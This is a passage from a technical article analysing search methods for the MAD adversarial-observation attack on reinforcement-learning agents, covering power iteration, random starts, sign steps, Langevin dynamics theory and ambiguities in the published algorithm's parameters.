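2. Compute the gradient of the score at $s + \xi d$, where $\xi$ is tiny ($10^{-6}$ in their experiments). Because the gradient at $s$ is zero, this gradient divided by $\xi$ is approximately the Hessian times $d$.
3. Rescale the result to length 1, use it as the new $d$, and repeat.

Each round multiplies the part of $d$ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue gradually dominates. If the second-largest eigenvalue is half as big, the part along its eigenvector halves relative to the dominant part in every round. Each round requires one gradient, whereas computing the eigenvectors directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs.

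One round was enough in tests by Miyato and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, classifiers trained with 4,000 labelled images had error rates of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four rounds. They infer that the largest eigenvalue was far above the second, and they warn that other models may need more rounds. A walking robot's policy could be one of them, since several torques may be about equally sensitive.

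Zhang and colleagues set aside second-order methods because they need more computation. That is fair for methods that compute the whole Hessian, but power iteration doesn't. One round takes a single gradient, while the SGLD search in their PPO training takes ten steps. The more serious drawback is that power iteration relies on the quadratic approximation. In the two-peak example, it returns whichever side the first random draw fell on. The attacker could fix this particular failure by scoring both $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, which takes extra evaluations of the policy but no more gradients.

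A simpler remedy is to start the search a short distance from the true observation. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) does this in TRADES, its training method for image classifiers. (This Zhang is not the first author of the MAD paper.) TRADES penalises the difference between a classifier's outputs on an original and a perturbed image. The paper notes that this difference has a global minimum at the original image, where its gradient is zero. The search therefore adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel once, then follows the sign of the gradient without adding more noise. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 0.031 and the search took ten steps of 0.007, enough to cross the box from one side to the other.

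The sign steps matter as much as the noise. Near the true observation, the gradient is almost zero, so plain gradient steps are very short. In the two-peak example, ten plain steps with a step size of 0.01 move a search from 0.001 to only about 0.0012, and reaching the limit at 0.1 would take roughly 190 steps. Ten sign steps of 0.01 reach the limit because each one moves the search by the full 0.01, however small the gradient is.

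This modest search was good enough to train robust classifiers. A TRADES classifier had 56.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack, compared with 47.04% for an earlier leading defence. A 1,000-step attack lowered the TRADES classifier's accuracy only to 56.43%.

Gradient ascent from a random start can still end at a poor maximum, and in the example it reaches the worse one half the time. Repeating the search from several random starts and keeping the best result reduces this risk. Five independent starts lower the chance of missing the better maximum to 1 in 32, but take five times the computation. Two searches from opposite starting points, $\delta$ and $-\delta$, would always find the better maximum in this example, though not in general.

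Restarts also need to be far enough apart. With a single torque, starts very close to the true observation have only two possible first sign steps, in exactly opposite directions, so hundreds of such starts would add little to the first two. Starts spread across the whole box can reach peaks that ascent from the centre would miss.

SGLD instead adds noise at every step, which moves the search off the flat point and may later move it out of a poor maximum. The table compares how much computation each method needs, where $T$ is the number of steps in one search.

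| Remedy | Gradient evaluations | Leaves the flat point | Leaves a poor maximum | Two-peak example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, $K$ rounds | $K$ | Yes | No | Better peak half the time |
| One small random start | $T$ | Yes | No | Better peak half the time |
| $R$ random starts | $R \times T$ | Yes | No, but another start may find a better one | Misses the better peak with probability $1/2^R$ |
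| Noise at every step (SGLD) | $T$ | Yes | Possibly | Depends on the noise level and number of steps |

### A familiar objective

When Zhang and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, one reviewer wrote that virtual adversarial training was "exactly the same regularizer" as theirs and should be cited, and described TRADES as a slightly different version of the same idea. The reviewer was referring to an earlier paper by Miyato's group, *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), which already contains both the zero-gradient argument and power iteration.

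Zhang and colleagues agreed that their MAD paper should cite the work on virtual adversarial training, and pointed out that it already cited TRADES. They argued that their theory was still valuable because not every technique from supervised learning carries over directly to reinforcement learning. In the final version, they acknowledge that the formulas look similar, but say that the SA-MDP justifies using the penalty in reinforcement learning and that the earlier methods were developed for quite different settings.

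The penalty for PPO agents and the one in virtual adversarial training both take the largest KL divergence between a network's outputs at an original and a perturbed input. They differ in the search method and in the shape of the budget, since Miyato and colleagues limit the perturbation's Euclidean length. The theorem linking changed actions to lost reward has no counterpart in image classification, where one prediction does not affect the next input. That theorem gives a reason to keep the divergence small, but it does not affect how to search for the perturbation that makes it large, so the less computationally demanding searches from image classification remain available.

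### What the stall does and does not justify

Zhang and colleagues start SGLD exactly at the true observation and report that it is "sufficient to escape the stationary point". A random start would also be sufficient. The gradient is zero at the true observation, so SGLD's first step consists entirely of noise and is in effect a random start with an unnecessary gradient evaluation.

Other work on trained agents has randomized only the starting point of the search. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, trained simulated robots to act similarly in similar states. Their penalty for Gaussian policies is the squared change in the mean action divided by its variance, which is the MAD score for torques of equal variance. They searched for the worst perturbation using ten noiseless steps of projected gradient ascent from a random start.

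Shen and colleagues also used this search to attack two robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah. Returns fell as the budget grew, but more slowly for agents trained with the penalty. The algorithm as printed takes plain gradient steps, so the distance it covers depends on how steep the policy is and how large the random start is.

DAPGD is a stronger example because it uses sign steps. Duan and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 once, then take 50 or 100 noiseless steps of 2/255 within a budget of 0.1. About 13 steps are enough to get from the centre of the box to its edge. They attacked agents that drive a simulated car in three navigation tasks. TPGD, which uses the search from TRADES and also adds noise only at the start, was the strongest of the seven rival attacks in all three tasks. The table gives the average return for each attack.

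| Task | No attack | TPGD, better of 50 and 100 steps | DAPGD, 50 steps | DAPGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| Button | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

Neither attack stalled. Doubling the number of DAPGD steps made almost no difference on Goal and Circle, which is consistent with a search that had already settled at a local maximum. On Button, the return fell a little further, but by less than the reported spread between experiments.

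These experiments show that a single random draw can be enough for an attack to get past the flat point and reduce an agent's return. Noise at every later step therefore needs a different justification, such as finding better maxima than a noiseless search that uses the same compute. In the two-peak example, that noise would have to move the search from −0.1 back past 0, against a gradient that pushes it towards −0.1 all the way. The experiments do not rule out a benefit from later noise, because none of them ran the same search with and without it.

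## Langevin dynamics and what its noise guarantees

Langevin dynamics comes from statistical physics, where it describes a particle that a force pulls one way while collisions with molecules knock it about at random. In an attack, the particle is the perturbed observation $x$ and the force is the gradient of the score $f$. The Langevin equation is

$$dX_t = \nabla f(X_t)\,dt + \sqrt{2/\beta}\;dW_t$$

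where $W_t$ is Brownian motion, whose change over a time $t$ is Gaussian with variance $t$ in every coordinate. The number $\beta$ is the *inverse temperature*, and $1/\beta$ is the *temperature*: the higher it is, the stronger the noise. A computer follows the equation in steps of size $\eta$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla f(x_k) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi_k$$

Here $\xi_k$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. This is the SGLD update for an attacker maximising a score. Most of the theory covers minimising a loss, so its gradient term has the opposite sign.

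The square root keeps the overall balance between the gradient's pull and the noise the same for any small step size. The variances of independent draws add, so ten steps of 0.001 have the same total noise and pull as one step of 0.01. Within a single step, however, cutting $\eta$ by a factor of 100 cuts the pull by 100 but the noise by only 10, so the noise can carry the search downhill over short distances.

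Papers use "temperature" for different quantities. *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Zhang, Liang and Charikar, 2017) uses it for $\beta$ itself. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the factor that multiplies $\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi_k$, which is the square root of $1/\beta$. Temperature here means $1/\beta$, so a setting of 0.01 in the 2020 paper is a temperature of 0.0001 here.

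### Where the search settles

Suppose a large number of independent searches run at once, and let $p(x)$ be the density of searches at $x$. In one dimension, the gradient carries searches uphill at a rate $p f'$, and the noise spreads them from crowded places to empty ones at a rate $p'/\beta$. The two flows cancel when $p' = \beta f' p$, which has the solution

$$p(x) \propto e^{\beta f(x)}$$

This is the *Gibbs distribution*. The same formula holds in many dimensions. *Convergence of Reflected Langevin Diffusion for Constrained Sampling* (2025) confirms that it also holds inside a bounded convex set if the search is reflected at the boundary.

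The ratio of the densities at two points depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{p(x)}{p(y)} = e^{\beta\,(f(x) - f(y))}$$

If $x$ scores 0.1 more than $y$, it is 2.7 times as likely at $\beta = 10$ and 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 100$. As the temperature falls towards zero, nearly all the probability concentrates around the global maximum, so a single draw is almost certain to be close to optimal.

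The temperature has to be lower when there are more coordinates. Suppose the best point is a corner of the box and the score falls linearly along each coordinate. Each coordinate then lowers the score of a draw by an average of about $1/\beta$, however steep the slope is, so a draw in $d$ dimensions falls short of the maximum by about $d/\beta$ on average. To come within 0.01 of the maximum on average, an attacker needs a $\beta$ of about 1,100 for Hopper's 11 coordinates and 37,600 for Humanoid's 376. At a smooth peak inside the box, the shortfall and the required $\beta$ are both half as large.

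### The price of a low temperature

A search stuck on a poor peak has to go down before it reaches a better one. Let $h$ be the height of the poor peak above the lowest point on the easiest way out. Zhang, Liang and Charikar cite a result by Bovier and colleagues that a Langevin search's escape time grows exponentially with $\beta h$. A low temperature therefore biases the search strongly toward the best peak, but may also keep it from ever getting there.

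In the two-peak example from the previous section, $f(x) = (x + 4x^2)^2$ with a budget of 0.1, the search can only leave the lower peak by passing through the true observation, where the score is 0. So $h$ equals the lower peak's score, 0.0036. The higher peak's score is 0.016 greater.

| Temperature | Escape time grows by a factor of | Density at better peak ÷ density at worse peak | Probability on the better side | Average score of one draw |
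|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $e^{0.72} \approx 2$ | $e^{3.2} \approx 25$ | 82% | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | $e^{3.6} \approx 37$ | $e^{16} \approx 9$ million | over 99.99% | 0.019 |
| 0.00001 | $e^{360} \approx 10^{156}$ | $e^{1600}$ | almost 100% | 0.0196 |

At a temperature of 0.00001, a search that falls to the wrong side stays there. At 0.005 it gets out easily, but its preference for the better peak is weaker than the factor of 25 suggests. The better peak is narrow, and much of the probability lies on the slopes, so the odds of finding the search on the better side are only 4.6 to 1. An average draw reaches 57% of the maximum score. (A uniformly random point in the box averages 0.0037, or 19%.)

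The search is still long at a temperature of 0.001, which looks like a good compromise. With a step size of 0.01, a search that starts at the worse peak needs more than 3,000 steps on average just to get back to the true observation, compared with more than 130 at a temperature of 0.005.

The compromise exists only because this example is easy, with a barrier that is small compared with the difference between the peaks. If the barrier were five times that difference, making the better peak 25 times as likely would multiply the escape time by $25^5$, or about 10 million.

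The right temperature also depends on the agent. For small perturbations, the MAD score grows with the square of the change in action. If a robust agent's action changes a tenth as much as an ordinary agent's, its scores are a hundredth as large, and the same temperature is effectively 100 times as high. With the plain Langevin update, an attacker who tunes the temperature on an ordinary agent and reuses it on a robust one may therefore search almost at random and overestimate the agent's robustness.

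### Cooling slowly

One way around the trade-off is *simulated annealing*, which starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. Grenander, and Geman and Hwang, suggested a Langevin version for image processing. In *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization*, Gelfand and Mitter analyzed it on a bounded set, with step size $A/k$ and noise variance $B/(k \log\log k)$ at step $k$. They proved that if $B/A$ exceeds a constant that depends on the function, the probability that the search is close to a global optimum tends to 1. They extended the result to unbounded spaces in *Recursive Stochastic Algorithms for Global Optimization in R^d* (1990).

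Under this schedule the temperature is $B/(2A\log\log k)$, which falls very slowly. It drops by 26% between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, and it takes about $5 \times 10^{20}$ steps to fall to half its step-1,000 value.

The escape time explains why the cooling has to be so slow. In continuous time, the schedule is a temperature of $C/(2\log t)$ at time $t$. Escaping from a peak of height $h$ then takes a time of roughly

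$$e^{h \cdot 2\log t / C} = t^{2h/C}$$

If $C$ is larger than $2h$, this is less than the time that has already passed, so the search keeps getting new chances to leave. If $C$ is smaller, or the temperature falls faster, a search on a poor peak may never leave it.

### From optimisation to Bayesian sampling

The name SGLD comes from *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011), which used the same update for a different purpose, to estimate how uncertain a model's parameters are after it has learned from a large dataset. Welling and Teh drew many sets of parameters from the posterior distribution, which gives each set a probability based on the data and prior assumptions, instead of looking for one best set. The spread of this Gibbs distribution represents the uncertainty they wanted to measure, so there is no reason to lower the temperature.

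Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics estimates the gradient from a small random batch, because computing it exactly would require the whole dataset at every step. Each update therefore has two sources of randomness, the choice of batch and the added Gaussian noise. The variance of the batch noise scales with the square of the step size, $\epsilon_t^2$, while that of the added noise scales with $\epsilon_t$. As the steps get smaller, the batch noise becomes negligible compared with the added noise.

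"Stochastic gradient" refers to gradients estimated from random batches of data, but an attack on a trained agent uses no batches. The attacker differentiates one fixed network at one observation, so the gradient is exact apart from rounding, and the only randomness is the noise that the attacker adds. Zhang, Liang and Charikar call the version with exact gradients Langevin Monte Carlo, which would also be a more accurate name for the attack's search.

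The original application also took far more steps than an attack does. In their simplest demonstration, Welling and Teh sampled two model parameters that had two likely combinations of values. They made 10,000 passes through 100 data points, using one point per step, for a total of a million updates. The resulting estimate of the posterior was very accurate.

### How long it takes to settle

Gelfand and Mitter's theorem is about the limit of infinitely many steps. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved a bound for a finite number of steps at a fixed temperature. Their assumptions, restated for an attacker who maximises, are these:

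- The gradient changes gradually from point to point. Networks built from smooth functions such as tanh can meet this condition, but ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps.
- Far from the origin, the gradient points back towards it, so the search cannot wander off.
- Any random error in the gradient is limited. An exact gradient has none.
- The starting point comes from a spread-out distribution. A search that starts exactly at the true observation breaks this condition, but only until its first noisy step.

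For a fixed function with exact gradients, their bound has two parts. Up to constants and logarithms in the first part,

$$\max f - \mathbb{E}\,f(x_k) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\beta(\beta+d)^2}{\lambda}\,\tau \;+\; \frac{d\log(\beta+1)}{\beta}$$

The first part measures how far the search still is from the Gibbs distribution. The attacker can make $\tau$ as small as desired, but the number of steps grows as $1/\tau^4$, so halving $\tau$ takes 16 times as many steps. The second part is the shortfall of a perfect draw from the Gibbs distribution, which is the $d/\beta$ from above with an extra logarithm.

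$\lambda$ is the *spectral gap*, the rate at which the influence of the search's starting point fades. It can be tiny when there are several peaks. The general estimate by Raginsky and colleagues allows $1/\lambda$ to grow exponentially with $\beta + d$. They note that the exponential growth in $\beta$ is unavoidable when there are several local optima, since it reflects the same escape times as before. The growth with dimension can sometimes be avoided. They give an example of a smoothed objective for which $1/\lambda$ depends on the radius $R$ of the smoothing region, through $e^{4\beta\gamma R^2}$ with a tunable constant $\gamma$, but not directly on $d$. For an attacker, the exponent would still grow with $d$, because a ball that covers a box with budget $\epsilon$ has a radius of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$.

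### Searching inside a box

The bound above assumes an unconstrained search, but an attack must stay within its budget. The simplest fix is to project each noisy step back into the allowed set, as PGD does. Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec (2015), in *Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo*, proved that this projected search approaches the target distribution in a number of steps polynomial in the dimension.

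Their proof requires the log of the target density to be concave, which for an attacker means the score must have a single peak. The MAD score curves the other way, with a minimum at the centre of the box, and may have peaks all around it.

The simplest target is the uniform distribution on a set that contains a ball of radius 1 and fits inside one of radius $R$. For this target, Bubeck and colleagues prove that on the order of $R^6 d^7/\tau^8$ steps are enough, where $\tau$ is the allowed error in total variation distance. A box with sides of length 2 has $R = \sqrt{d}$, which gives $d^{10}/\tau^8$. For Hopper, where $d = 11$, and an error of 0.1, that is about $3 \times 10^{18}$ steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. A random number generator can sample from the same box with 11 draws. The bound does not show that this many steps are needed. Bubeck and colleagues say that they were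 aiming for the simplest polynomial-time analysis, and their preliminary experiments suggest that the method is much faster in practice.

Lamperski (2020), in *Projected Stochastic Gradient Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling and Non-Convex Learning*, dropped the requirement of a single peak, so his theorem fits the attack much better. The allowed set must be convex and bounded, which a box is, and the gradient must not change faster than some rate $\ell$. After $T$ steps of a suitable size, the distance between the search's distribution and the Gibbs distribution is at most a constant times

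$$T^{-1/4}(\log T)^{1/2}$$

The constant depends on the temperature. Convergence is fast when $D^2\ell\beta < 8$, where $D$ is the diameter of the set, but above that threshold the guaranteed rate falls exponentially with $D^2\ell\beta$. Lamperski's bound on the number of steps needed to reach near-optimal scores grows slightly faster than exponentially with the dimension.

The fast regime turns out to be of no use for a MAD search. A box with budget $\epsilon$ has $D = 2\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the condition becomes $\beta < 2/(\epsilon^2 d\,\ell)$. The MAD score and its gradient are both zero at the centre. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\ell$, the score can therefore be no higher than $\ell\epsilon^2 d/2$ anywhere in the box. Multiplying the two bounds gives

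$$\beta \max f < 1$$

The density at the best perturbation is then less than $e \approx 2.7$ times the density at the true observation. So whenever the theorem guarantees fast convergence, the search converges to something close to random guessing. In the two-peak example, the fast regime covers temperatures above 0.044, and at 0.044 the better side has only 52% of the probability.

Outside the fast regime, the guarantee can be far too pessimistic, because the theorem covers every function with the same $D$ and $\ell$, including much harder ones than the example. At a temperature of 0.005, the exponential in Lamperski's rate is about $e^{17}$, or tens of millions, whereas the barrier in the example slows the escape by a factor of only 2.

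Recent work has improved the methods for bounded sets without removing this obstacle. *Convergence of Reflected Langevin Diffusion for Constrained Sampling* again assumes the equivalent of a single peak. *Constrained Dikin-Langevin diffusion for polyhedra* (2025) keeps the search inside the set with a matrix that rescales movement according to position, instead of using reflection. The method is meant for sets with many flat faces, where reflections are awkward to simulate. A box is one of these sets, but projection already handles it with little computation.

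*Non-Reversible Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling* (2025) adds a rotating component to the movement to speed up the search. It also reports an earlier finding that a smaller set makes the search settle faster. A MAD search loses part of that gain, because halving a small budget also cuts the scores to about a quarter. The attacker then has to cut the temperature to a quarter to keep the same preference for the best peak, which leaves $D^2\ell\beta$ unchanged.

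Du, Feng and Zhu (2026), in *Sharp hypocoercive convergence estimates for underdamped Langevin dynamics with specular reflection*, give the search momentum and let it bounce off the walls like a billiard ball. Their method settles at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$, a version of the spectral gap, is the rate for ordinary reflected Langevin dynamics. When $m$ is 0.0001, that could mean a hundredfold speed-up. But even if the full square-root improvement held, it would only reduce the factor of $e^{360}$ in the two-peak example to $e^{180}$.

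### Reaching a good point once

An attacker needs the search to reach a good perturbation only once, even if it doesn't settle there, provided the attacker keeps the best point found. Zhang, Liang and Charikar therefore studied the *hitting time*, the number of steps until the search first enters a chosen target set. Their version of SGLD starts at a random point, cancels any step that would leave the allowed set, and returns the best point it has visited.

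They bound the hitting time using the *restricted Cheeger constant*, which measures bottlenecks. It is the smallest ratio, over all regions outside the target, of the probability at a region's surface to the probability inside it. A small value means some region is hard to leave. The bound on the number of steps grows as the inverse fourth power of this constant.

With enough steps and a suitable temperature, the search finds an approximate local optimum in polynomial time, meaning a point where the gradient is close to zero and no direction curves strongly towards better scores. The curvature condition matters for MAD because it rules out the true observation if the agent is sensitive enough. *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Chen, Du and Tong, 2019) proves tighter bounds. Under suitable conditions, the time to reach a point with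 zero gradient does not depend on the dimension. This result doesn't help a MAD search that starts at the true observation, because the gradient there is already zero.

Reaching a local optimum is a much weaker guarantee than reaching the best one. Zhang, Liang and Charikar warn that if the temperature is too low, their search can end at the worst local optimum. The noise lets the search get past small bumps. Changing the function by up to $1/\beta$ everywhere alters their constant by a factor of at most $e^2$, so the search can efficiently leave any peak that such a change would remove. In the two-peak example, such a change can remove the worse peak at a temperature of 0.005 but not at 0.00001.

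Two of their assumptions fit an attack badly. First, the allowed set must have no sharp corners, meaning that a small random step from any point must stay inside with a probability of at least one third. From a corner of Hopper's box, that probability is 1 in 2,048. Rounding the corners would satisfy the condition but exclude some perturbations. Second, the result on local optima requires the score to fall towards the boundary, which Gelfand and Mitter also require. An attacker can meet this condition by adding a penalty near the edge of the budget, but the most damaging perturbations are often at the edge.

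Keeping the best point visited suits an attack well. In Bayesian learning, evaluating the objective at every step would require a pass through the whole dataset. An attacker already computes the score when it computes the gradient, so only the last point needs an extra evaluation. The search can then run at a temperature high enough to move between peaks, and the spread of the Gibbs distribution does less harm. Finishing with a few noiseless steps from the best point would recover more of the score lost to noise.

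### A search of ten steps

At $T = 10$, the number of steps that Zhang and colleagues use in PPO training, the factor $T^{-1/4}(\log T)^{1/2}$ in Lamperski's theorem is 0.85. It takes about 2 million steps to fall to 0.1, and the bound also multiplies it by a constant that grows with the dimension and, at useful temperatures, exponentially with $\beta$. Theorems of this type therefore imply nothing about where ten steps will end.

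In the two-peak example, with a temperature of 0.005 and a step size of 0.01, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. After ten steps, a search that starts at the true observation is typically about 0.035 away from it, where the score is less than a tenth of the maximum. A search that starts at the worse peak has a chance of less than 1 in 300 of getting back to the true observation within ten steps. Over so few steps, the noise does little more than move the search off the flat point, which a single random draw would also have done.

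Raising the step size to 0.1 increases the noise to about 0.03 per step, and ten such steps can cross the box. This may well make a better attack, but the theorems rely on steps small enough to follow the Langevin equation closely. Steps this large are closer to a random scan of the box with an uphill bias. The published attack also departs from the equation because it moves by the sign of its noisy gradient.

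## The attack step by step

Zhang and colleagues present the MAD attack as a short loop, Algorithm 3 in the appendix of their 2020 paper. It minimises a loss, the negative of the KL divergence:

$$L(\hat{s}) = -D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

The attacker supplies the policy, the true observation $s$, the number of steps $T$, a step size $\eta$, a noise parameter $\beta$, and a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. The loop then runs as follows:

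1. Start at the true observation, $\hat{s}_0 = s$.
2. Draw $\xi$, one standard Gaussian number for each coordinate.
3. Compute the noisy gradient $g = \nabla L(\hat{s}_{t-1}) + \sqrt{2/(\beta\eta)}\;\xi$.
4. Replace each coordinate of $g$ with its sign, +1 or −1.
5. Move to $\hat{s}_t = \hat{s}_{t-1} - \eta g$.
6. Reset any coordinate that has passed its limit to that limit.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there have been $T$ moves, then show $\hat{s}_T$ to the agent.

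Without step 4, these steps would be the Langevin update. Step 5 multiplies the noise by $\eta$, which gives $\eta\sqrt{2/(\beta\eta)} = \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}$, the usual Langevin noise scale. Subtracting the gradient of the negative divergence means adding the gradient of the divergence, so the search moves toward higher divergence.

Zhang and colleagues describe step 4 as a projection that suits the shape of the budget. As in FGSM, the gradient's sign gives the best step for a linear function when the budget limits only the size of each coordinate's change. If the budget limited Euclidean length instead, the equivalent step would rescale the whole gradient to a fixed length.

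On the first pass, the gradient is zero, so step 4 takes the sign of pure noise and moves every coordinate by $\eta$ in a random direction. For Hopper, this puts the search at one of the 2,048 corners of a small box around the true observation. The value of $\beta$ doesn't affect this move, because taking the sign discards the size of the noise.

### A wrong sign in the appendix

An earlier part of the same appendix describes SGLD for training robust agents, with a different formula:

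$$\hat{s}^{k+1} = \text{proj}\left(\hat{s}^k - \eta \nabla R(\hat{s}^k) + \sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi\right)$$

Here $R$ is the MAD score, which the search should maximise. Subtracting its gradient lowers the score and moves the search back towards the true observation, where the score is zero. In a program that followed this formula literally, only the noise would move the search away from the true observation.

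This looks like a misprint. Algorithm 3 has the right sign, and *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) gives the training formula with a plus. Unlike Algorithm 3, the training formula does not apply the sign function. It takes an ordinary gradient step, adds noise and projects the result back into the box.

### What the sign step changes

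Algorithm 3 moves every coordinate by the full $\eta$ at every step, whereas an ordinary gradient step barely moves a coordinate with a small gradient. The gradient influences only the direction of each move, and noise can change a move only by flipping its sign.

How often that happens depends on the size of the gradient relative to the noise. If one coordinate of the gradient of the KL divergence is $h$, and the noise added to it has standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{2/(\beta\eta)}$, the coordinate moves in the wrong direction with probability $\Phi(-|h|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 46% when $|h|$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, 16% when they are equal, and about 1 in 740 when $|h|$ is three times $\sigma$.

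A coordinate that has almost no effect on the action therefore moves at random. After ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, it is typically about $0.32\epsilon$ from its true value. This weakens the attack very little, because the box limits each coordinate separately.

The sign step also means that the Gibbs distribution no longer describes where a long search settles. Langevin dynamics needs an average move proportional to the gradient, but here the average move is

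$$\eta\left[2\Phi(h/\sigma) - 1\right]$$

which levels off at $\eta$ once the gradient is well above the noise. When the noise is much larger than the gradient, the average move is roughly proportional to the gradient again, at $\eta h\sqrt{\beta\eta/\pi}$, with a variance of about $\eta^2$. A Langevin search with the same average move and variance has an inverse temperature of

$$\beta' = 2\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{\pi\eta}}$$

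So even in this regime, the search's effective temperature differs from the one the attacker chose and changes with the step size. With a chosen temperature of 0.00001 and a step size of 0.01, the effective temperature is about 0.00028, or 28 times as high.

In the two-peak example, where the MAD score is $(x + 4x^2)^2$ and the budget is 0.1, lowering the temperature to 0.00001 multiplies the time a Langevin search takes to escape the lower peak by about $10^{156}$. A search with sign steps of 0.01 and the same chosen temperature takes only about 3 million steps on average to get from that peak back to the true observation. Neither search would escape in ten steps, but the gap shows that the theory of Langevin dynamics is of little use for predicting the behavior of Algorithm 3, which would be more accurately called "noisy sign ascent".

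Some later work uses the noisy gradient itself instead of its sign. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* describes its MAD attacker as using the same SGLD optimiser as Zhang and colleagues. Its algorithm has the same noisy gradient, but takes a plain step and projects the point back into the box, which makes it a genuine projected Langevin search. It also stops early if both the observation and the estimated value of the action have almost stopped changing. This is risky near the true observation, where both can also change very little at the start of the search, so the algorithm can stop too soon.

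### Two readings of one number

Algorithm 3 leaves $T$, $\eta$ and $\beta$ for the attacker to choose. The published values come from training:

| Agent | SGLD steps | Step size | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 | $\epsilon/10$ | 0.00001 |
| DDPG | 5 | $\epsilon/5$ | 0.00001 |

The training budget $\epsilon$ grows gradually to its final value, and the step size grows with it. Zhang and colleagues also write that ten steps were enough for both PPO and DDPG, which does not quite match the five they list for DDPG.

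The value of $\beta$ is ambiguous. It divides the noise in the formulas, so it is an inverse temperature there, and the text beside the training formula describes it that way. Algorithm 3 uses the phrase "(inverse) temperature parameter". But in the two lists of training settings, $\beta = 0.00001$ is labelled the "temperature parameter". If 0.00001 is the temperature, the $\beta$ in the formulas should be 100,000.

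For Hopper, with a budget of 0.075 and ten steps, $\eta$ is 0.0075. The two readings then give very different amounts of noise:

| Reading of 0.00001 | Noise added to the gradient | Noise in a step without the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 5,164 | 39 |
| Temperature | 0.052 | 0.0004 |

A step of 39 would be more than 500 times the whole budget. Taking the sign masks this by cutting every move to 0.0075, but it cannot restore the gradient's influence. Suppose a torque has a standard deviation of 0.1, its mean changes by 2 for each unit of some coordinate, and the search has already shifted that mean by 0.1. The KL divergence then has a gradient of $2 \times 0.1 / 0.01 = 20$ in that coordinate. The coordinate moves in the wrong direction 49.8% of the time with noise of 5,164, but practically never with noise of 0.052.

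The algorithm as printed makes sense only under the temperature reading. Under the other reading, the attack is a random walk that ends closer to the true observation than a uniformly random point in the box usually is. It should then do less damage than the random attack Zhang and colleagues use as a baseline, but MAD did far more damage than that baseline to their ordinary Humanoid agent.

Under the temperature reading, if gradients are around 20 and the noise is around 0.05, the noise matters only in the first step and in coordinates that barely affect the action. The attack is then close to plain sign ascent from a random start.

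The paper does not make clear which value the experiments used, and the program may differ from the printed algorithm. Andam and colleagues report that the original code for training robust agents mistakenly multiplies the SGLD noise by an extra factor of $\eta$. This would happen if a programmer added the noise for a complete step, $\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}$, to the gradient before multiplying by $\eta$. Most later codebases were built on this code and, according to Andam and colleagues, inherited the mistake.

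They argue that the mistake makes the noise very small early in training, when the budget and the steps are tiny, so the search behaves almost like ordinary gradient ascent and stalls at the true observation. That follows if the code takes plain steps, as in their formulas. But if it uses only the sign of each component of the step, as Algorithm 3 does, even tiny noise makes the first step full length.

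The extra factor also weakens the case against the inverse-temperature reading. For Hopper at the full budget, the factor would lower the noise on the gradient from 5,164 to about 39. A gradient of 20 would then move its coordinate in the right direction about 70% of the time, enough for a weak but working attack. A developer who reuses the code should therefore check the size of the noise instead of relying on the parameter's name.

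### Ten steps on the two-peak example

The two-peak example shows how each reading affects a complete search. The search maximises the score itself, taking ten steps of 0.01 from the true observation at 0. The better peak, at 0.1, has a score of 0.0196, and the worse one is at −0.1. The gradient is never larger than about 0.5, while the noise on it has a standard deviation of about 4,500 under the inverse-temperature reading and 0.045 under the temperature reading.

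Three steps show how the noise affects the search over the temperature reading. Suppose the search is at 0, where the gradient of the score is zero, and the noise pushes it right to 0.01. The gradient there is 0.022 to the right. If the noise is 0.013 to the left, the gradient is larger, so the search moves right again to 0.02. There the gradient is 0.050 to the right, but if the noise is 0.067 to the left, the search moves back to 0.01.

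Sign steps keep the search on 21 evenly spaced points, so a short calculation gives its exact chances of success. The table also includes the version with plain steps and a projected point, and sign ascent with noise only in the first step.

| Search | Reading of 0.00001 | Ends at the better peak | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | Inverse temperature | 0.1% | 0.0010 |
| Sign steps | Temperature | 29% | 0.0086 |
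| Plain steps | Inverse temperature | 50% | 0.0116 |
| Plain steps | Temperature | 0% | 0.000002 |
| Sign steps, noise in first step only | Either | 50% | 0.0116 |

Under the inverse-temperature reading, Algorithm 3 averages about 5% of the maximum score, compared with 19% for a single point drawn uniformly at random from the box. The search reaches the better peak only if all ten coin flips come up the same way.

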